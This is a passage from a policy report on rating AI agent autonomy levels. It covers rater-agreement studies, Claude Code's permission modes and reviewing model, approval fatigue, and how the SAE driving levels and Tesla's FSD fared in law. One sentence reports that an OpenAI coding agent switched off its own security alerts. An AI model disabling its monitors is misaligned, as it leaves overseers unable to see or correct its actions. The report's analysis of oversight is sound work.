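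A regulator could use reviews to reach better decisions, but should measure reliability before any review. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of failures in systems made of several AI agents, three people independently labelled 536 cases, and the researchers calculated agreement from those initial labels only. Kappa was lowest, at 0.37, for the category covering repeated or stalled progress. The researchers used this result to identify which boundary was unclear and wrote an explicit rule for it.

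Experts also disagree about when an agent should involve a human. For *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators read 156 scenarios and chose whether an agent should act, ask, request or refuse. Alpha was 0.44 for the four options and 0.54 for the simpler choice between acting and not acting. One annotator gave the highest confidence rating to 155 of their 156 answers, but agreed with the other two on only 80% and 74% of the simpler choices. The annotators were judging what agents should do, so better information about how an agent works might not have resolved their disagreements.

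### A rule that stops at the first match

The alpha of 0.93 in *You Shall Not Pass!* is much higher than the figures for applications and tasks. That study surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft about where they did and did not want AI involved in their work. The researchers divided the answers into 1,535 statements about particular tasks and sorted them into five levels:

- **Level 1:** AI has no role.
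- **Level 2:** AI makes suggestions.
- **Level 3:** AI does the work, but a human must approve it.
- **Level 4:** AI decides and acts unless a human vetoes it.
- **Level 5:** AI decides and acts on its own.

The researchers wrote a decision rule for assigning the levels. The assessor works through a fixed series of questions, starting with the least autonomy, and stops at the first "yes". The first question is whether the developer refuses all AI involvement, which is level 1, and the next is whether the developer accepts only suggestions. Later questions cover approval, vetoes and monitoring. Lists of typical phrases help the assessor answer each question. Statements that fall between two levels can receive a boundary label such as "L3–L4", and about 8% did.

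One developer was happy for AI to take over code review, but only if a human checked the result. An assessor who focused on "take over" might choose level 4 or 5. Under the rule, the assessor reaches the question about approval first and stops at level 3. The rule determines which part of a mixed statement takes precedence, much as the ranking of disorders in DSM-III determined which diagnosis came first.

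Three language models applied the rule to every statement, and the majority decided the label. To check the results, two researchers, one of whom had not helped develop the rule, independently classified the answers of 67 developers. Agreement, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was 0.94 between the two researchers, and 0.95 and 0.92 between each of them and the models.

Statements like these are easier to classify than systems. They were already about autonomy, and each was short, complete and identical for every rater. Someone assessing an agent has to find the relevant settings, work out how they interact and decide which of the agent's many actions count.

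It is hard to tell how much the rule contributed, because nobody classified the same statements without it. The researchers also finalised their lists of phrases using the full set of answers, including those they later used to test agreement, so the rule might work less well on answers with unfamiliar wording. A better test would have two groups of assessors classify new cases, one using the scale alone and the other using the scale and the rule.

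Despite the high kappas, raters could also disagree about which side of a legal threshold an AI falls on, because quadratic weighting gives little weight to differences of one level. A regulator might well draw the line between levels 3 and 4, which in this study separates AI that needs approval from AI that does not.

A regulator who borrowed the rule would also need to reconsider the order of its questions. The coding agent edits files without approval but asks before it changes the live database. The question about approval comes before those about vetoes and independent action, so the agent would probably be classified at level 3. Assessors might agree on this, but a developer could get level 3 for almost any agent by adding one minor request for approval.

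Starting with the most autonomous level would have the opposite effect. The assessor would first ask whether the agent takes any significant action without human control, then whether it takes any that a human can only veto. The coding agent would be at least level 4, because it edits files unless someone objects. Either order could produce consistent ratings. The original order suits a survey of the limits developers place on AI, while the reverse suits a regulator concerned about the most an agent can do unsupervised.

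### Comparing the three studies

| | Cihon and colleagues | Shao and colleagues | *You Shall Not Pass!* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was rated | 10 agent applications | 844 work tasks | Statements by developers |
| Assessors | 3 researchers | 52 AI experts, at least 2 per task | 2 researchers and a panel of 3 language models |
| What they could see | Source code | Task descriptions, plus their knowledge of AI | The developers' written answers |
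| Statistic | Fleiss' kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | Alpha and quadratic-weighted kappa |
| Agreement | 0.64 overall, 0.30 to 0.67 by attribute | 0.51 | 0.92 to 0.95 |

Some of these gaps look larger than they are because the studies used different statistics. Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the levels, so a weighted measure might have given Cihon and colleagues a higher figure. But weighting can hardly explain the whole difference between 0.30 for actions and more than 0.9 for written statements.

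Only Cihon and colleagues had people rate actual agents, so their study is the most relevant to regulation. It suggests that assessors can agree fairly well about a specific feature of the code, such as whether interactions have a set limit, but less well about what all the features together allow an agent to do. Shao and colleagues had by far the most assessors, but those assessors predicted what AI could do rather than examining a particular product. None of the three studies tested assessors paid by a developer, or developers trying to obtain a lower autonomy level.

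### Scales in use without a test of agreement

There appears to be no published test of whether independent assessors give the same agent the same level on Feng and colleagues' scale. The closest is the AI Agent Index, in which Staufer and colleagues used the scale to describe 30 agents from public information. Each expert covered the same categories of information for every agent, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. The team found discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 entries (less than 3%) and resolved them by discussion.

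That low rate is almost no evidence about autonomy levels, because most of the 45 entries for each agent covered other matters, such as its price, website and developer. Only 30 of the 1,350 entries were autonomy levels, so reviewers could have disputed every one of them and the overall rate would still have been below 3%. Reviewers were also checking somebody else's answers rather than rating the agents independently, so they may have accepted reasonable answers that they would not have chosen.

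*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses Feng's levels to help sort agents into three risk tiers. The user chooses an autonomy level and scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. An agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or is at level 5. The paper acknowledges that users may interpret the scoring differently, and the framework also appears not to have been tested for agreement between them.

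In one of their own examples, they give a typical transaction agent, which carries out purchases and payments, a score of 1 for "action authority" and place it in the medium tier. In their scoring guide, 1 means "read-only or advisory" and 3 means "full transaction execution authority". An assessor who followed the guide literally could well choose 3, which would move the agent to the high tier.

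Such disagreements matter more because a single high score is enough to place an agent in the high tier. Suppose an agent deserves no 3s, but each assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving it a 3 on each of the 12 dimensions. If these errors are independent, each assessor has a 46% chance of placing the agent in the high tier (1 − 0.95¹²), and two assessors will disagree about the tier half the time. One mistaken score will not change the tier of an agent that clearly deserves several 3s, so the rule works better for obviously dangerous agents than for those just below the line.

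Companies face the same uncertainty when they write their own scales. *Separating Capability from Permission* says its company chose five levels partly so reviewers could apply the framework consistently. But the framework places "some AI coding tools" at A3 and "advanced AI coding agents" at A4, so reviewers would have to decide whether the coding agent in the opening example was advanced.

### Language models as assessors

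A regulator with thousands of agents to classify might want language models to do some of the work. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, models agreed with each researcher about as well as the researchers agreed with each other, which is encouraging. But the models classified short statements using a detailed rule, so the result may not apply to classifying agents.

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used a language model to apply the Human Agency Scale and other measures to nearly 250,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The model placed 72% of conversations at H4, where the human leads and the AI assists. The researchers had first tested each measure by comparing a model's labels with human labels for ten conversations from another dataset. The labels initially matched only 56% of the time, and the researchers then rewrote the instructions until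 all the labels matched.

The researchers had adjusted the instructions to fit those ten conversations, so the perfect score does not show how accurate the model would be on new ones. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 74%. The researchers also checked that the model did not put nearly everything in one category, but a model can use a wide range of labels and still assign them wrongly.

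Models can also be biased raters. The researchers extended three other scales from five points to six to discourage the model from defaulting to the middle value. On an autonomy scale, the same tendency could push ratings towards level 3, however the agents are designed.

Automated classification may be more practical for individual components of an agent. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents by whether each tool reads data, analyses it or changes something outside the agent. This question is narrower than the one about actions in Cihon and colleagues' study because it concerns one tool at a time. The tool classifications also do not establish an agent's level of autonomy. Stein points out that this depends on the agent's configuration, since the same coding agent can be set to ask for permission or to act without asking.

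Using several models does not guarantee independent judgements. *You Shall Not Pass!* used models from three companies because models from the same family may share errors. Models from different companies could still make the same mistake if they all relied on a developer's misleading description. Staufer and colleagues used a model more cautiously, to search for sources and flag possible errors in the Index. The model saw the existing entry before answering, which may have influenced its answer, but a person then checked its sources and made the final decision.

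## Why one deployed agent can fit several autonomy levels

Assessors who agree on the facts can still give a product different levels if they are rating different things. "The agent" can mean a language model, the product built around it, that product with particular settings, one session or a single action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run on any of several Claude models, which also power a chatbot and other companies' agents. A level assigned to the model would cover all of these products, while one assigned to Claude Code would apply whether a user approves every command or none.

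Suppose 60 of 100 agents have a default setting at one level and an optional setting at a higher one. Two assessors could agree on the level of every setting and still disagree about all 60 agents if one rates each agent by its default setting and the other by its highest. Better definitions of the levels would not help, because neither assessor has misread the current ones.

### From single levels to ranges

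Feng and colleagues assigned each example product one autonomy level, based on public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025. They also listed the controls a product must offer at each level.

| Level | Required controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user manages the plan, and the agent waits for a request or approval before acting | ChatGPT Canvas, Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | User and agent can hand work to each other and see shared progress | OpenAI's Operator |
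| 3 | The user can give detailed feedback, beyond simple approval | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| 4 | The agent seeks approval for consequential actions, and the user can set the conditions | SWE-agent, Manus, Devin |
| 5 | Emergency off-switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

The AI Agent Index applied the same scale to products as they stood at the end of 2025, and it often gives a range of levels. Operator was at level 2, but the Index places ChatGPT Agent, a later OpenAI product that also operates websites, at levels 2 to 4. Gemini Deep Research was at level 3, while the Index places "deep research" features at levels 3 to 5 and ordinary chat within the same product at level 1. Microsoft Copilot was at level 1, but agents that businesses build with Microsoft Copilot Studio often run at levels 3 to 5.

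These comparisons do not establish that any one product became more autonomous, because the later products are not identical to the earlier ones and the Index may have covered more of their settings.

Ranges are more accurate than single levels but harder to use in law. The Index places Claude Code at levels 1 to 4 on a five-level scale, a range so wide that a second reviewer would have little reason to disagree. If a legal duty began at level 3, the range would not settle whether the duty applied.

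Some products also change level between design and use. HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses build agents from templates. The Index puts Breeze at levels 1 to 3 while a customer designs an agent, and at level 5 once database changes trigger that agent automatically. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a running Breeze agent. If there is none, the agent fits no level, because level 5 requires an off-switch.

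The Index relied on published material and ran no experiments. For platforms such as Breeze, it rated the most capable agent a customer could readily configure. It gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 had substantive comments.

Companies often don't publish the information an assessor would need. The researchers found no published information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, including 135 of the 240 on safety. For many business agents, they could not tell whether a customer can monitor an individual run. Only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. Companies may have done more than they disclose, but an outside assessor cannot rate unpublished evidence.

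### One coding agent, six settings

Claude Code shows why a single product needs a range of autonomy levels. Anthropic's documentation describes six "permission modes", which set what the agent can do without asking. The levels below follow from the controls in Feng and colleagues' table.

| Permission mode | What the agent does | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks before most edits, commands and network access | 1 or 3 |
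| Plan | Explores the code and writes a plan, but normally edits nothing until the user approves it | 2 or 3 |
| Accept edits | Edits files in the project folder freely, but asks before most other commands | 3 or 4 |
| Auto | Works without routine prompts while a second AI model reviews its actions | 4 |
| Don't ask | Refuses any action that would need permission and never waits for the user | 4 or 5 |
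| Bypass permissions | Carries out almost every action immediately | 4 or 5 |

Claude Code's manual mode meets the level 1 requirement that the user approve actions before the agent takes them. But a level 1 user also plans the work, whereas Claude Code can plan a whole task itself, as a level 3 agent does. Plan mode is just as ambiguous, because the user can edit the plan directly, as at level 2, or ask for changes and wait for a new version, as at level 3. The Index compares plan mode to a simple chatbot, which suggests level 1.

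Auto mode fits level 4 best, because the agent involves the user mostly when it cannot proceed. The second model's reviews do not lower the level, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever made the initial request, and the reviewing model did not make it. If that model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The agent's level can therefore drop during a task without anyone changing the settings.

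In the last two modes, the level depends on whether anyone is present. If a user is at the keyboard, they can interrupt and redirect the agent, so it isn't at level 5. In an automated process with nobody watching, both modes look like level 5. "Don't ask" is one of the most restrictive modes, since the agent can take only actions that need no approval or were approved in advance. A ban on level 5 could prohibit "don't ask" in an unattended process while allowing auto mode with a user present, even though auto mode gives the agent much more freedom.

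Users can switch modes with a keystroke. They can also choose auto mode when they approve a plan, which takes the session from level 2 or 3 to level 4. An assessor who rated whole sessions would have to choose between the highest level reached and the level that lasted longest.

### What users do with the settings

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best data on how people use these settings. The company measured Claude Code's "turns", which run from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. An assessor could therefore classify the same agent as one that returns to its user within a minute or one that works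 alone for most of an hour, depending on whether they looked at typical or extreme use.

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. All of these users had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study was an unusually heavy user. Part of the difference may therefore be due to the kind of people who become heavy users rather than to experience with the agent.

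Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change in how people supervise the agent. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Automatic approval suggests level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, but a user who watches the work and redirects it is acting more like a level 3 consultant. Two people with identical settings could therefore be at different levels if only one of them watches the agent.

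The autonomy level an agent appears to have also depends on the task. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so an assessor would see it consult users less when testing it on easy tasks than on hard ones.

The study also sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified each action from its context and found signs of human involvement in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. These figures are upper limits, because Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

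Claude also scored each action's autonomy from 1 to 10, without fixed criteria for each score. Anthropic treats the scores as useful only for comparing actions. Anthropic could not reliably link the actions into sessions or see how its customers had set up their agents. A regulator that asked Anthropic for those agents' autonomy levels would therefore get data about actions instead.

### Updates change the default

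At the time of that study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview that users had to switch on. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Later versions extended the default to other plans. A user who never opened the settings could therefore have gone from manual mode to auto mode through an update.

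The default still varies between customers. Sessions start in manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, although their users can switch to auto mode. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off remotely, which also makes sessions start in manual mode. Two assessors testing the same version on different accounts or days could therefore find different defaults.

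### Approvals given without reading

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests probably concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

A controlled experiment provides stronger evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

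Anthropic had a stake in this result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers may also have been less careful than usual, because they worked in an artificial environment where mistakes could not damage their own projects. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that constant requests make people careless but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

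These results bear on the puzzle Cihon and colleagues raised about approval after several searches versus approval of every mouse click. If reviewers' attention at work declines as it did in the experiment, an agent that requests approval for every click may be under weaker control by its fiftieth request than one that requests approval only before releasing new software.

Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out an action. Many of those rejections may reflect a preference for another approach rather than concern about safety, but they suggest that users read plans more carefully. If a few careful decisions give users more control than hundreds of approvals given without much thought, counting approvals would rank agents' autonomy incorrectly. However, an agent that rarely asks for approval must recognise which actions are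 important enough to ask about, which Feng and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

### Agents that direct other agents

Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI. Suppose a person asks one agent to update a company's website, and that agent assigns parts of the work to ten others. Each of the ten asks the first agent for approval before every action, so each meets the level 1 requirement for approval. The person sees only the finished website. A rule that exempted level 1 agents could exempt all ten, even though no human had approved any of their actions.

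Regulators could prevent this by counting only human involvement, which is closer to what most regulation means by autonomy. They would also need to rate the group of agents as a whole. Otherwise an assessor could choose too low a level based on the one agent that consults a human. Two of the applications that Cihon and colleagues inspected had such an agent.

Claude Code partly protects against this problem. In auto mode, the reviewing model checks each subordinate agent's task, actions and final report. It applies the same rules as in the main session and ignores any permission mode in the subordinate agent's configuration. These checks limit what the agents can do, but they do not involve a human.

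Such systems may also need more than one scale. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026), a guide for software engineers, separates the freedom given to one agent from the coordination of many. Osmani also considers it normal for an engineer to move between several levels in a day, sometimes within a single task.

### Can a developer fix the level?

Feng and colleagues would reply that autonomy is a design decision, so a developer can choose a level, build the controls to match and declare it. Their certificate would state only the maximum level, so it would stay valid if a user chose a stricter setting.

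Claude Code's settings partly support this view. An administrator can disable auto mode across a company, and running sessions leave that mode once the new setting reaches them. Anthropic could presumably sell an edition with only the stricter modes, which an assessor could certify at a lower level. Many users probably would not want it, since a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

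Without such restrictions, classifying products by their maximum level would put very different products and users in the same category. Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent both reach level 4 in the Index, while Breeze and the web browser Comet reach level 5. A duty that began at level 4 would apply to all four, even for customers who approve every action. That would be reasonable for safety testing before release, because the developer chose to offer the more permissive settings. But a court deciding liability after an accident would need a record of the session as well as the certificate, because it would have to know which setting was active at the time.

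Frequent updates would make certificates hard to maintain, even with the faster renewal that Feng and colleagues suggest for minor changes. Testers evaluated version 2.1.205 of Claude Code in July 2026, and by late November the documentation referred to version 2.1.302. If Anthropic skipped no numbers, that is 97 new versions, or roughly five a week. Most of them probably had little effect on autonomy, but somebody would have to check which ones had a larger effect.

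Who makes the design decision is also not always clear. A business that builds an agent on HubSpot's platform chooses the agent's triggers and decides whether it needs approval, while HubSpot supplies the underlying software. Staufer and colleagues note that neither company fully controls or sees the other's contribution. A certificate for the platform could state only the highest autonomy level that customers can give an agent, so each finished agent would need its own rating.

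A declared level is also accurate only if the agent operates as designed. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a coding agent that had been told not to send messages on a workplace chat app had switched off security alerts, as The Korea Times reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

Feng and colleagues' reply therefore works best if the label applies to one version of the product with a specific permission mode, set of tools and environment. Assessors could check most of these details in the settings, so they should agree more often. They would still need a rule for ambiguous cases such as manual mode, and evidence of how closely people supervise the agent in use.

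## Driving automation levels in law

Several autonomy scales for AI agents borrow from an older one for cars, which regulators already use. SAE International, an engineering standards body, published the car scale in 2014 as standard J3016, building on levels from a German government institute. California classes vehicles at Level 3 and above as autonomous and requires permits for them. China also issues test permits by level, and Volkswagen received one for a Level 3 system in October 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

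### The questions that separate the levels

The current version of the standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines the "dynamic driving task" to include steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to what happens there, but not choosing a destination. The level depends on whether the human or the system does each part of this task, which of them takes over if something fails, and whether the system works only in certain conditions.

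| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and responds | Takes over on failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | User, when needed | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Any a typical driver could manage |

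A Level 2 driver must watch the road throughout and step in without being prompted. A Level 3 user can stop watching but must be ready to take over when the system alerts them. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over, because it can stop the car safely by itself.

From Level 2 upwards, a single question separates each level from the next. For example, a feature that drives in traffic jams is Level 4 if it can always handle a failure itself and Level 3 if it sometimes relies on the driver, so it cannot be both. SAE International also rules out fractions such as 2.5. Two assessors who give the same answers must therefore choose the same level, which is not true of most scales for AI agents.

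Automation levels apply to individual features, not to the whole car. One car might have Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance and Level 4 parking, and its level at any moment is the level of the feature in use. Rating Claude Code's permission modes separately would follow the same principle.

A higher level does not mean a more capable system. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car that handles open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International therefore calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that their order does not indicate merit or sophistication. Legislators still treat the levels as ordered when they impose a duty on systems at "Level 3 or higher".

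### Design intent instead of measurement

According to J3016, levels are "assigned, rather than measured". They reflect what the manufacturer designed a feature to do and expects the user to do. A Level 5 car that encounters a road it cannot handle is still Level 5, and a Level 3 user who falls asleep is still responsible for taking over. SAE International considers it impossible to specify tests that would conclusively establish a feature's level.

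This rule makes agreement easy when the manufacturer's intention is clear, because every assessor can copy the declared level. Without a declaration, assessors lack a fact they need. The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a research consortium, developed a method for sorting features into SAE levels and tried it on examples. Its *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* notes that correct classification requires a description of how to use each feature from the manufacturer, the company that the law would regulate.

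Design intent also assigns responsibilities that people may not fulfil. *Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article that calls the levels a liability for automated vehicles, begins with the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in 2018. Tesla denied responsibility, saying the crash could have happened only if Huang was not paying attention. JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023) describes two crashes in which automation controlled the steering, speed and brakes, but prosecutors charged the human operators. The article criticises the prosecutors for ignoring "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. A Level 2 label may accurately describe the driver's duty but be a poor guide to how closely anyone is supervising the car.

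### Tesla and California's regulator

By November 2020, Tesla was testing a feature for city streets with employees and a few customers. The feature was part of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a package that costs extra, whereas the simpler Autopilot comes with every new Tesla. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had to consider whether cars with the feature were autonomous vehicles.

If the feature was Level 3 or above, Tesla could not let ordinary customers use it without a deployment permit. Tesla would also have to disclose every crash on public roads, even those under manual control, according to Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022).

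Tesla declared its "Full Self-Driving" software Level 2. It told the DMV that the software could not recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and many other hazards, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). In December 2020 it added that the final release would also be Level 2. According to The Deep Dive, Tesla expected no changes that would "shift the responsibility for the entire DDT [dynamic driving task] to the system".

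Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was predicting Level 5 by the end of 2021. When DMV officials asked about this in a call that March, a Tesla representative replied that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality", according to notes released by the California DMV (2021). The representative said that reaching higher levels would require roughly one or two million miles between driver interventions.

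J3016 contains no such requirement, and the answer treats the level as a measure of performance. The answer also shows why testing for a level would be difficult. The pilot cars had driven about 153,000 miles. Even if no driver had intervened, Tesla could have been 95% confident only that the rate of interventions was below one per 51,000 miles. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one per million miles would take about three million miles without an intervention.

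The DMV accepted Tesla's account. In an April 2021 letter, it noted that Tesla had called the feature Level 2 and would seek permits before operating anything at Level 3 or above on public roads.

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist, disagreed in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021). They argued that FSD was Level 4, or at least Level 3. Under J3016, a feature designed for Level 4 keeps that level during testing, even if a test driver has to supervise it. Tesla's website described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". On this view, Tesla's customers were test drivers for an unfinished Level 4 system.

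Tesla's letters point to the opposite conclusion, because J3016 refers to the intent for the production version, and Tesla had told the DMV that this version would be Level 2. Widen and Koopman replied that Tesla might keep FSD in testing indefinitely and never issue a "final release". They added that one letter described only what the software could do at the time, not what Tesla was designing it to do. J3016 does not explain how to choose between a manufacturer's conflicting statements, so assessors who followed its rule could still reach different levels.

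In January 2022, the DMV told Lena Gonzalez, chair of the state Senate's transportation committee, that it was "revisiting" its position. Reuters reported that the DMV's reasons were recent software updates, videos of dangerous use, federal investigations and the opinions of other experts. Several of these reasons concerned how the cars behaved on the road more than what Tesla intended.

### Different levels for the same system

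Commentators have continued to disagree about FSD's level:

| Assessor | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2020–21 | 2 | The system does not perform the entire driving task |
| California DMV, 2021 | 2 | Tesla's description |
| Widen and Koopman, 2021 | 4, or at least 3 | Tesla's stated design aims |
| Daily Journal, a legal newspaper | 4 | The car can drive itself in certain conditions |
| Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, 2025 | 2 | The software does not make the car capable of driving itself |

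Classifications of Tesla's software differ by up to two levels and fall on both sides of the line at which California requires a permit. Better definitions would probably not have resolved the disagreements, since Tesla and its critics applied the same definitions to different statements by the company. This comparison is not a reliability study, because the software changed over these years and the DMV's assessment was not independent of Tesla's.

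The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, was able to act without settling Autopilot's level, because its power to demand safe products did not depend on the level. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) refers to Autopilot as a system "which Tesla described" as Level 2. After discussions with the regulator, Tesla had recalled every model with Autopilot because the system's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances.

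### From levels to advertising

The California DMV's formal case against Tesla concerned Tesla's advertising. The DMV's *Accusation* (2022) began proceedings against one of Tesla's licences. In its December 2025 decision, the DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, according to the agency's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Electrek reported that the judge called the second name "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

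The case also depended partly on the website sentence that Widen and Koopman had cited. They read it as evidence of what Tesla was designing, while the DMV read it as a false claim about what the cars could already do. Tesla argued that the sentence described a future aim, but the judge pointed out that it was in the present tense. The DMV was right about the advertising, but Widen and Koopman could still be right about the level, because under J3016 a feature designed for Level 4 keeps that level even if it performs badly. However, the DMV said that the cars "cannot now" operate as autonomous vehicles, which implies that it still did not consider FSD Level 3 or above.

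Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Konnath (2026) reported in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* that Tesla still asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the DMV's order, calling it "deeply flawed".

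In October 2026, a US appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers pursue class action claims over Tesla's self-driving promises (Claims Journal, 2026, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*). The same month, Tesla renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany's transport ministry objected that "Full Self-Driving" was misleading because the driver remains fully responsible. The US name has not changed (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*).

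Permit rules gave Tesla a reason to declare a low level of automation, while customers were likely to pay more for a car that sounded highly autonomous. Advertising law discourages companies from declaring a low level to regulators while advertising high autonomy to customers. But the DMV did not reach its decision until more than four years after the advertising at issue began in May 2021.

### The UK's self-driving test

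The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a two-part "self-driving test" instead of using the SAE levels. The vehicle's designers must intend one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

The first part of the Act's test, like J3016, concerns design intent, and the second adds the evidence of performance that J3016 leaves out. The Secretary of State for Transport decides whether a vehicle passes the test for particular places and circumstances, and can then authorise it for use in them. The Act requires safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

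FSD, as Tesla describes it, would fail this test because a driver has to monitor the road. A prototype intended for Level 4 would also fail if it drove badly. Officials would not have to settle the argument between Tesla and its critics over whether FSD is Level 2 or Level 4, because neither a supervised system nor an unsafe one would pass.

Authorisation also changes who is responsible. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who generally cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives. That responsibility passes to the company behind the vehicle, usually its manufacturer or software developer, which can face regulatory penalties. The user must still take over when the vehicle gives proper warning, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. In civil claims, the insurer compensates the victim under the Automated and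 Electric Vehicles Act 2018 and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) describes the British approach as using levels of autonomy to allocate liability, and proposes a similar approach for AI agents. The Act's main distinction, though, is whether an authorised feature is driving. It also separates features that need a user-in-charge from those that do not, but it has no scale of five or six levels.

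British law gives companies a reason to seek the higher classification, because it protects their customers from prosecution, whereas in California that classification mainly brings permit and reporting requirements. A British manufacturer can still avoid authorisation by selling a supervised system, but its customers remain responsible for the driving. The Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

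Having a single authority decide prevents assessors from issuing conflicting labels, but its officials could still treat similar vehicles differently or change their standards over time. As of 2025, the government planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, so it is too early to know how consistently officials will apply the test.

### Which of these conditions AI agents meet

Driving automation levels are workable in law partly because driving is one task, engineers can list its parts, and traffic laws define acceptable performance. Most AI agents are not limited to one such task. The same agent may write code, send emails and buy goods in one session, with different human involvement in each. A regulator could get closer to the driving case by classifying one activity at a time. For payments, it could ask who starts the transaction, who checks it and who can reverse it.

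It would still be harder to say who takes over when an agent fails than when a car does. A car can usually pull over, but an agent that stops halfway through changing a database may leave it unusable. Developers would have to specify what a safe stop means for each kind of work.

Agents can meet the second condition, a declared design. Under J3016's approach, the two assessors of the coding agent could settle their disagreement about the comment box by asking what the developer expects the user to do. If the manual requires the user to review every plan, the agent would be at level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale, even if most users ignore the plans. But a developer could add that requirement just to obtain the lower level. The Tesla case suggests checking such declarations against the company's advertising, and the British test suggests checking them against the product's behaviour.

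Britain authorises self-driving vehicles for particular places and circumstances. A regulator could similarly limit an AI agent's classification to the version and settings that its developer declared.

Legislation can meet the third condition by appointing an authority to decide. The authority would be most useful if it had to answer one question about one activity, such as whether an agent can make a payment that no human has checked. If it had to give a general-purpose agent a single overall level, it would face the same ambiguities as any other assessor, and its decision would settle the agent's legal status without making the level more accurate.

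## How rules and proposals for AI agents use autonomy

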